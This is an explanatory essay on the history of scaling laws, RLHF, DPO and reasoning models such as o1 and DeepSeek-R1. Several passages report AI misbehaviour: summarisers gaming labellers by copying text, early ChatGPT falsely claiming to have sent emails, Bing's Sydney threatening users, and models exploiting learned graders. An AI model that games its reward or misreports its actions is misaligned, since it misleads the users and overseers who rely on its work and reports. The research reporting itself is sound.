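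Hardware was probably not the obstacle. If Kaplan's largest model trained for the standard 250,000 steps, it needed about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about four GPU-years on the P100s that trained the first transformer. Baidu had already used 50 GPU-years. The model would have needed several GPUs to fit in memory, but Google was already splitting networks across GPUs in 2014.

Rosenfeld's study is even better evidence, because it reached a joint formula for model and data size using models of at most about 45 million parameters and datasets at least three years old. A university group could have done much of that work in early 2018. The missing step in Baidu's paper was to treat compute as a budget and ask how best to divide it. GPT-2 plausibly prompted that question, since a developer planning ever larger models has to answer it. If so, researchers spent 14 months of the gap waiting for a demonstration.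 Otherwise, nearly all of the gap was idea-limited.

### The 26 months to the correction

DeepMind's correction needed no new idea or new kind of chip. Rosenfeld's paper had the formula and the method for finding the most compute-efficient combination of model and data size, and Kaplan's paper had the compute relation. DeepMind's direct test of the two laws used 10^21 FLOP per model, slightly less than Kaplan's largest run, so OpenAI could have run the same test in 2019. The smaller of the two models would have needed about 60 billion tokens, more than the 23 billion in Kaplan's dataset, but a developer could have collected more text or used the same text several times.

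Kaplan's paper, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", also contained reasons for doubt. It noted that Hestness's group had found the opposite relationship, with data growing faster than model size. Its own laws also conflicted, since avoiding overfitting required data to grow with compute as C^0.54, but the recommended split increased it only as C^0.26. Kaplan's group calculated that the laws would have to break down at or before about a trillion parameters, and speculated that this might be where transformers had extracted all the reliable information in text. An appendix adds that the group had not tried higher learning rates for short runs, and the published comparison of learning-rate schedules used one model with 3 million parameters.

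These warnings are easier to spot in hindsight. The fitted lines were very straight, the predicted breakdown was far beyond any model of the time, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then worked remarkably well. Its developers had no obvious reason to suspect that a smaller model would have been better. A convincing test was also expensive, because the two laws were hardest to tell apart in small models. Chinchilla used about 500 times as much compute as Kaplan's largest run, though GPT-3 had already used more than half as much as Chinchilla.

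The gap was therefore mostly time in which nobody had checked the first answer, plus the unknown time DeepMind spent on its 400 runs and on Chinchilla. Faster researchers could have shortened the wait for someone to doubt that answer, and two runs at 10^21 FLOP would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

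## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from preference learning to ChatGPT

Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, which is a poor guide to how it will answer a question. GPT-3 is a base model, meaning OpenAI trained it only to predict text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave it a short program and asked what one of the lists in the code was for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options and no answer, as a web page containing that question might well do.

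OpenAI fixed much of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first in InstructGPT and then in ChatGPT, both released in 2022. RLHF's central formula dates from 1952, and the method had already worked on simulated robots in 2017, so something else must explain why ChatGPT took another five years.

### The method, step by step

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for how well the model has done. In chess this is easy to define. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and RLHF learns the reward from those judgements. Developers normally start by training the base model on answers that people have written (supervised fine-tuning). Then they do the following:

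1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the best or ranks them.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that agrees with those choices.
3. The language model practises on new prompts and adjusts its weights to earn higher scores. In this role, it is called the policy.

Step 2 uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

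P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The formula then predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.73. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. The loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the response the person chose, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, a gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the scores would lower A's to 0.77 and raise B's to 1.23, increasing the predicted probability of B from 0.27 to 0.61. In practice, training updates the network's weights, which also changes the scores of similar responses.

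The reward model has learned only from responses much like those of the starting model. A policy that moves far away from them may find strange text that scores well by accident. Step 3 therefore subtracts a penalty:

R = r − β · log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability the policy gives to its response, ρ is the probability the starting model gives to the same response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made 100 times more likely loses 0.46 points, so it is worth producing only if the reward model scores it that much higher.

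The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in July 2017. Another network estimates the reward the policy can expect on a given prompt. PPO makes responses that score above the estimate more likely and others less likely, and limits how much one update can change the policy.

### From ranking to backflips

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for ranking items that people had compared in pairs. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, in which a person watches a program and signals approval or disapproval, and the program learns to predict the signal. TAMER did not use comparisons, so it did not need the 1952 formula. In 2011 and 2012 several groups used preferences instead of ratings. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag asked people to compare whole attempts at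 a task. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of short clips, but a program supplied the judgements. These systems relied on hand-coded features, and the tasks were small.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, removed the need for hand-coded features. DeepMind's network learned to play Atari games from the screen in December 2013. Schulman's TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, followed in February 2015, and DeepMind's A2C came in 2016.

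*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined these algorithms with human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The reward model trained on these choices while the policy was learning. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results, and on one game the policy never got past the first level. In the best-known demonstration, which had no true reward to match, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

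For an Atari game, the team estimated that the method cost only about $25 in compute and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training worked badly, because the policy soon reached situations missing from the reward model's training data. In Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

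### Summaries

Paul Christiano had intended to move on to language models immediately. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that Alec Radford helped him build an LSTM prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team on the problem that year, and it published its first results in September 2019.

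Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Labellers chose the best of four responses. 5,000 such choices were enough to tune the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the tuned model to the original at least 86% of the time.

Summarising was harder. After 60,000 choices, the model had largely learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and a hurried labeller can check for it quickly, so the training had rewarded something the researchers did not want.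 The labellers made the same choice as the researchers on only 46% of the Reddit examples. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%.

Ziegler's team had also tried to collect labels continuously during training. A bug in any part stopped the whole process, and bad labellers often went unnoticed until their choices had shaped the model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, instead sent out comparisons in large batches, gave labellers detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a chat room. Agreement between labellers and researchers rose to 77% on two-way choices, compared with 73% among the researchers.

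The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on it to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Part of the advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, but some of it remained after the team corrected for length.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and published the paper in March. The team trained the model on the range of tasks customers were giving GPT-3, rather than on a single task. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to about 33,000 others. They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then trained the policy with reinforcement learning on another 31,000 unlabeled prompts.

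On held-out customer prompts, people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. The prompts came mostly from people already using early instruction-following models, which favoured InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues found similar results on prompts written for the original GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

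Labellers can prefer one model to another without it being more capable. InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tests, and mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered most of the lost performance. The 1.3-billion-parameter model knew no more than GPT-3, but it was much more likely to attempt what the customer had asked for, which mattered more to the labellers on everyday prompts.

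Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

### ChatGPT

Schulman led the work on ChatGPT and described it in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had worked on WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. People who ask questions want to ask follow-ups, so a conversational version was the obvious next step. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of 2022.

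OpenAI regarded its separate work on instruction-following models as the flagship. When GPT-4 finished training in August, the company gave it the instruction training first, and for a while people forgot about chat. Schulman's team later merged the chat and instruction data. He thinks chat was the better format partly because labellers understood it. Most people have some idea of what a helpful robot should say, whereas "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" confused both the labellers and the model.

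OpenAI never published the amount of labelling behind ChatGPT. According to Schulman, early versions produced false claims of having sent emails or called an Uber, and roughly 30 sample responses stating that the model could not do such things fixed the problem, even for abilities the samples did not mention.

About 30 or 40 friends and family members tested ChatGPT before its release. Schulman told Manke of UC Berkeley that they liked it but none of them raved about it, and OpenAI's staff were more excited about GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised Schulman.

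### The three times

Bradley and Terry's formula predates the field of reinforcement learning. If the field was ready in 1992, when Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon taught itself backgammon with a neural network, then TAMER came about 17 years after it became possible, and preference-based reinforcement learning came two years after TAMER. No start dates are available for either, so we can't separate the time before work began from the time spent working.

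The later links have better dates. The count in the table starts in September 2011, when Akrour's group presented its method. The start of the backflip project is set at January 2017 because Christiano joined OpenAI full-time that year.

| Advance | Last prerequisite to arrive | Ready date | Waiting (months) | Unused (months) | Working (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | TRPO | February 2015 | 41 | 23 | 5 |
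| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | GPT-2 | February 2019 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| The same, if the first GPT was enough | GPT | June 2018 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | The 2019 paper | September 2019 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | The 2020 paper | September 2020 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | January 2022 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Christiano had written about the approach in 2015, so the 23 unused months before the 2017 paper were not due to a lack of the idea. He says that most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. Researchers still had to show that 900 comparisons could be enough.

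Only the step to language models clearly depended on having a base model. The failed LSTM prototype is good evidence of this, because the same people already had the same method and a working reward model for robots. It is less clear how good the base model had to be. Ziegler and colleagues ran some of their experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the first GPT. That model learned to write more cheerful text when a classifier replaced the human labellers.

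From 2019 to early 2022, labelling and engineering limited how fast the work progressed. Reading the summaries was probably quick. Assuming two minutes for each of Stiennon's 64,832 comparisons, 40 full-time people could have finished in about a week and a half. It took longer to find people who judged as the researchers wanted, check their work, and repeat the cycle with each improved model. Faster researchers could have written the software and instructions sooner, but people would still have had to do the labelling.

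OpenAI did not spend all of the ten months before ChatGPT's release working on it. For some of those weeks, a few dozen testers had the chatbot while the company turned its attention to GPT-4. Google had also published chatbots, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2022, but Schulman described them as being for fun and unable to help anyone restructure code. Nobody at OpenAI was in a hurry, because nobody knew how much the public wanted the product.

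### Was the reinforcement learning necessary?

The third step of RLHF, PPO, is complicated because it keeps a policy, a reward model and a value network in memory together. PPO was not essential if a simpler method would have worked. Still, Ouyang and colleagues found that each addition helped. Labellers preferred GPT-3's outputs when it was given a good prompt, more so after it was trained on demonstrations, and most after PPO.

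A fairer test compares PPO with other ways of using the same human judgements. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that reviewers had rated highest, without reinforcement learning, and trained text-davinci-003 using PPO with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between the two models was modest. According to the discussion below his post, they may also have differed in their pre-training data, which weakens the comparison.

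Patel asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that with GPT-3.5 they could have come "pretty close", but not by training once on human-written answers, because it is hard to train a model to imitate those exactly. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs, retrain it on them, and repeat, a process that requires human judgment but not PPO.

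Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and his colleagues at Stanford published in May 2023, goes further and removes both the reward model and the practice stage. It starts from the best possible policy for the penalised reward R:

π(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is a response and Z makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β · log Z

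The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers A to B then depends only on the policy and the starting model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = β · log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β · log(π(B)/ρ(B))

A developer can put this directly into the loss from step 2 and train the language model on the comparisons with ordinary backpropagation. At the start, π equals ρ, so d is 0 and the prediction is 50%. Training then makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model.

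When GPT-4 judged the Reddit summaries, DPO's beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. DPO's advantage may depend on how well PPO is tuned. In 2024 Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO in all their tests.

DPO needed no new hardware or data. Ziegler and colleagues had published the formula for the best policy in 2019, to measure how far short of it PPO fell, and DPO follows from that formula in a few lines of algebra. Nobody published that algebra for another 44 months. DPO was therefore idea-limited, and a team that had it in 2019 could probably have avoided much of the engineering that Christiano describes.

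Developers have since used both DPO and reinforcement learning. Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 in 2024 after finding that it took less compute than PPO at large scale and worked better. DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with a simplified PPO that has no value network, using reward models for general helpfulness and automatic checks for answers that a program can verify. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, with supervised learning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning remains useful, but Llama 3 shows that a good chatbot can be trained without it.

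Removing PPO from the list of prerequisites mainly shortens the working time. It changes no ready date in the table, because PPO had been public for 19 months when GPT-2 appeared. The preference comparisons are harder to remove because even DPO needs them, preferably new ones of each improved model's outputs. Schulman has since suggested that a chatbot of ChatGPT's standard was possible by 2018 or 2019, which is a much stronger claim.

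### How much did the work speed things up?

Christiano published his post in January 2023 partly to answer people in AI safety who thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more profitable. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but outside the top 10. He made a "wild" guess that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

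He argues that others would have done the same work soon. Training on good examples works nearly as well, he says, and the case for RLHF would have become obvious as models improved. He says Schulman worked on reinforcement learning, turned to language models after GPT-3, and would have built ChatGPT or something equally good anyway.

A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver disagreed in the replies to the post. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had built an RLHF system by then, and its staff had largely come from OpenAI. He also pointed to the time since GPT-3 as a sign that nobody else was about to build one. He gave this as a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

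Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved greatly since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He argued that this gap between perception and reality would have closed later anyway, probably with GPT-4. The two then narrowed their disagreement by comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment in 2023. If that total was $200 to $500 billion, $10 billion is 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into advanced AI and feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

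The estimate of weeks is for the release of ChatGPT and the estimate of a few days is for one person's contribution, so they do not contradict each other. They are related only by the question of whether a chatbot trained without RLHF would have been good enough to sell. Oliver's best evidence came the next month, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and argued with users. He took this to be what supervised training alone produces. His interpretation relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and a rushed release could also have caused the behaviour.

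DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, co-wrote the paper, so it hardly counts as independent work. Florian Böhm and his colleagues in Darmstadt are a better example. In 2019, at the same time as Ziegler's team, they trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and optimised a summariser against it. Reward learning for text would therefore probably have continued without OpenAI, though nothing suggests that the Darmstadt group planned to spend two years developing it into a product.

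## Reasoning models, from worked solutions to o1 and DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out useful working, often at great length, before it answers. People judged the answers used to train ChatGPT, but a program does much of the judging for a reasoning model by comparing its final answer with a known one. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method for training one with DeepSeek-R1 four months later. Researchers had already published a small version of the same training loop in March 2022.

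### The recipe

The developer needs many problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a numerical answer or coding tasks with tests. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. They differ because the program picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
2. A checker looks only at the final answers and gives each solution a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
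3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the solutions with higher rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A common algorithm for step 3 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO, the algorithm behind ChatGPT. In place of PPO's value network, GRPO uses the average reward of the group, which saves memory. Each solution i gets an advantage

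A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The weights then move in the direction

average over i of [ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i) ]

where π(y_i) is the probability the model gives to solution y_i. Like PPO, GRPO also limits the size of each change and penalises drift from the starting model.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so the right solutions get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Suppose also that the right solutions set up an equation and the wrong ones guess, and that the probability of setting up an equation is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is a single score. This probability starts at 0.25, so u starts at −1.10. A step of size 1 raises u to −0.67 and the probability to 0.34.

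If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 solutions per problem, a model that succeeds once in ten tries has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct solution, while a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance. The recipe therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems, and the availability of such a model may have determined when o1 appeared.

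### Written working, 2017 to 2022

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the answer. Translation networks of Bahdanau's type scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing among the five options. The team's own network, an LSTM that wrote small programs, scored 36.4%, mostly by solving problems that needed one or two operations. Without the explanations, it failed to learn the task because there were too many possible programs to search. Explanations of more than 200 tokens were common, and attention over such lengths filled the GPU's memory, so the team trained on one slice of each solution at a time.

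Four years later, OpenAI introduced an easier set of problems, GSM8K, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021). It contains 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. People wrote both the problems and the solutions. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% after training on the full solutions, but only 5.2% after training on the answers alone. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from the sizes they had tried and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to reach 80% with the same training data.

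They therefore trained a second network, called a verifier. A model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned to predict which ones reached the right final answer. At test time it picked the best of 100 new solutions, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With more than 400 solutions, accuracy began to fall, apparently because the verifier rated some wrong solutions highly. This procedure contains the first two steps of the recipe. The team did not use the results to retrain the model that wrote the solutions, although John Schulman, who had led the work on PPO, was a co-author.

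In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained Google's models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. A larger model predicted the output of programs by tracing them line by line, but it could handle only 1,024 tokens at once and write at most 512. The traces fit within these limits for just 212 of the 500 test programs, so longer working needed models that could handle longer texts.

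*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) found that large models could write out useful working without extra training. The prompt included eight worked examples, a technique the paper called chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. PaLM was then a new Google model, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model was probably a version trained to follow instructions.

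| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Worked examples hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical solutions. Wei and colleagues ran two controls to find out why the examples helped larger models. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the working, it scored about the same as it did without working, so extra calculation alone was not the reason. It also scored about the same without working when it wrote the working after the answer, so the model was using the working to reach the answer. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that ended in the right answer,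 and the reasoning was sound in 48 of them. So when a problem's answer is hard to guess, a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the reasoning is sound.

### STaR

Two months later, in *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained a model on its own solutions. They used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and a prompt containing a few worked examples. The model tried every training problem, and a program kept the solutions with the right final answer. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on those solutions, then used the improved model to try all the problems again. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for the working, and trained it on that working as if there had been no hint.

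On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the score was 72.5%. GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained on answers alone, and a GPT-3 model 30 times larger, trained the same way, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, the score rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

Zelikman and colleagues show that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the earlier example with eight solutions, one step of the same size with those rewards would raise the probability of an equation from 0.25 to 0.29 instead of 0.34, because the wrong solutions would not contribute to the update.

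STaR also differed from the later recipe in using only the model's most likely solution to each problem. Zelikman and colleagues tried more varied sampling but found it counterproductive, because the model more often reached right answers through bad reasoning and then learned that reasoning. Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as long as generating one, and even with one solution per problem they had to cap the number of training steps on GSM8K to keep the run from taking prohibitively long. GPT-2 could not begin improving through STaR, even on arithmetic.

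Stanislas Polu, Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already used a similar loop in February 2022 to train a model to write formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every line. The loop depended on a model previously trained on a large body of mathematics and on a separate network that estimated how promising each partial proof was.

### Grading each step

Much of the published work after STaR rewarded the steps of a solution as well as the answer. In November 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding steps with rewarding only final answers on GSM8K. Both methods produced about as many right answers, but rewarding steps led to fewer reasoning errors. In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier on 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Choosing from many solutions to each competition problem in a test set, it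 picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for a verifier trained on final answers.

The labels are laborious to collect. As *AutoPRM* (2024) describes it, an annotator compares the model's solution with a standard one and looks for the first significant error. Steps before the error count as correct and later steps as incorrect. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model in training can learn to exploit a learned grader's mistakes, a weakness that automatic checking had removed. The model has much less room to exploit a program that compares two numbers. For reinforcement learning, the cruder signal that OpenAI had used to train verifiers in 2021 was enough.

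### o1

OpenAI has not published its training method for o1, so accounts of its development come from journalism and interviews. According to press reports from November 2023, Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021, on the hypothesis that language models would reason better if given more time and computing power to respond. According to TechCrunch's history of the work, reposted as Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team teaching models to solve high-school math competition problems. TechCrunch dates the breakthrough to 2023, when OpenAI combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering.

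Fortune (2023) repeated a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that a secret OpenAI project called Q-star had solved grade-school maths. The day before the board dismissed him that November, chief executive Sam Altman told a summit that he had been in the room for an advance "in the last couple of weeks". He may have meant the same result. GPT-4 could already solve about nine in ten GSM8K problems when prompted with worked examples, so if the reports are right, the advance was presumably in how the new model had learned.

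OpenAI's credits for o1 show how directly it descends from the earlier work. The foundational contributors include Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju of the GSM8K paper, Jason Wei of the chain-of-thought paper, and Lightman. Three more of the GSM8K paper's authors, Jerry Tworek, Mark Chen and Łukasz Kaiser, were among the leaders. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o, its general-purpose model, solved 12%.

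### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. It first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated to cover R1), training used GRPO with no human-written solutions, and simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from about 16% to over 70%, and its solutions grew longer.

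*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore made R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. It mixed the resulting model's best solutions with ordinary data to make about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned again. Finally, it ran reinforcement learning again, adding a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness.

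Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. It also relied on reinforcement learning over long written solutions and used a different algorithm from GRPO, so GRPO was convenient but not necessary.

### Growth since R1

Later work has scaled up both model size and thinking time. *Ring-Zero* (2026) scales R1-Zero's approach to a trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three researchers at the core of that effort said that thinking time had gone from seconds to hours. Alex Wei, one of the three, calls the final push a "mad dash" in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* It took two months,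 though it built on other teams' work.

An olympiad answer is a proof, so there is often no final number to compare, and this has brought back step-level checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes 2026 work that trains step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human labels, and proposes replacing the learned verifier with a programmed check on each step. Developers also build software environments where a program can check the outcome of a long task.

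In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues questioned how much reinforcement learning adds to the base model. Models trained with it did better than their base models on a single attempt at each problem, but when both had enough attempts, the base models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. Nvidia researchers disputed this a month later, reporting that much longer training did lead to solutions that the base model never found.

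### Which base models respond

Most early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) warns that these may be unrepresentative, because the Qwen2.5 base models already followed instructions well and re-examined their own work. The study applied the recipe to ten base models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B and two Mistral models. Accuracy improved substantially in most cases, although the models behaved quite differently from one another during training. The oldest, Mistral 7B, dates from September 2023, so the recipe did not need a base model as recent or as large as DeepSeek-V3.

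In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause of the differences. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under the same training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved far more than a Llama model of the same size. The Qwen model more often showed four habits from the start:

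- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or splitting the problem into parts
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

To test whether these habits caused the improvement, they fine-tuned the Llama model on a small number of examples that showed them, and it then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well if they showed the habits, so the Llama model had lacked the habits more than knowledge of arithmetic. Further training on mathematical web pages that showed the habits also helped.

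*OctoThinker* (2025) reached a similar result by training Llama models on more text before reinforcement learning. The first stage used about 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, to steadily improve the models' mathematics. A second, shorter stage used a lower learning rate and added long worked solutions, which shaped how the models wrote. After that, reinforcement learning worked about as well on them as on Qwen.

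So the base model matters, but mostly because of the text it was trained on, and a developer can add that training with fairly little compute. DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion further tokens, including 120 billion tokens of mathematics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By the 6ND rule, that took about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 7% of GPT-3's training compute. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the model solved 51.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 60.9% by majority vote over 64 attempts. Google had done something similar by June 2022, when its Minerva model, trained on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, reached 50% on MATH by majority vote.

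These experiments are imperfect evidence about 2022, because another language model wrote Gandhi and colleagues' examples and newer base models have probably read a good deal of chatbot-written reasoning. In 2022 people would have had to write most of that reasoning themselves, but writing a few thousand examples would still have been a modest job compared with ranking responses to 33,000 prompts, as labellers did for InstructGPT.

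### Why STaR took 30 months to become o1

The need for a better base model explains only a small part of the delay. STaR's model began by solving 3.1% of GSM8K, which left few correct solutions to reinforce, but GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, five months after the STaR paper. Hardware also explains little of the delay. DeepSeek later reported that R1-Zero's training took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, under 4% of the GPU time V3 had needed.

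The early results also gave little reason to persist. STaR scored 10.7% on GSM8K, about half the 20.6% that Cobbe and colleagues got by training a model of the same size on human solutions. Their best verifier system reached 55%. These comparisons favor Cobbe's models, because they used a calculator and the 55% came from a far larger one. Even so, researchers in 2022 had good reason to prefer verifiers, and the tests of varied sampling on GPT-J were evidence against the step that later mattered.

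Short thinking times may also have hidden the effect. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, members of the team recall that backtracking emerged when the model had longer to think. If so, a group that tried only short solutions would have seen an ordinary small gain.

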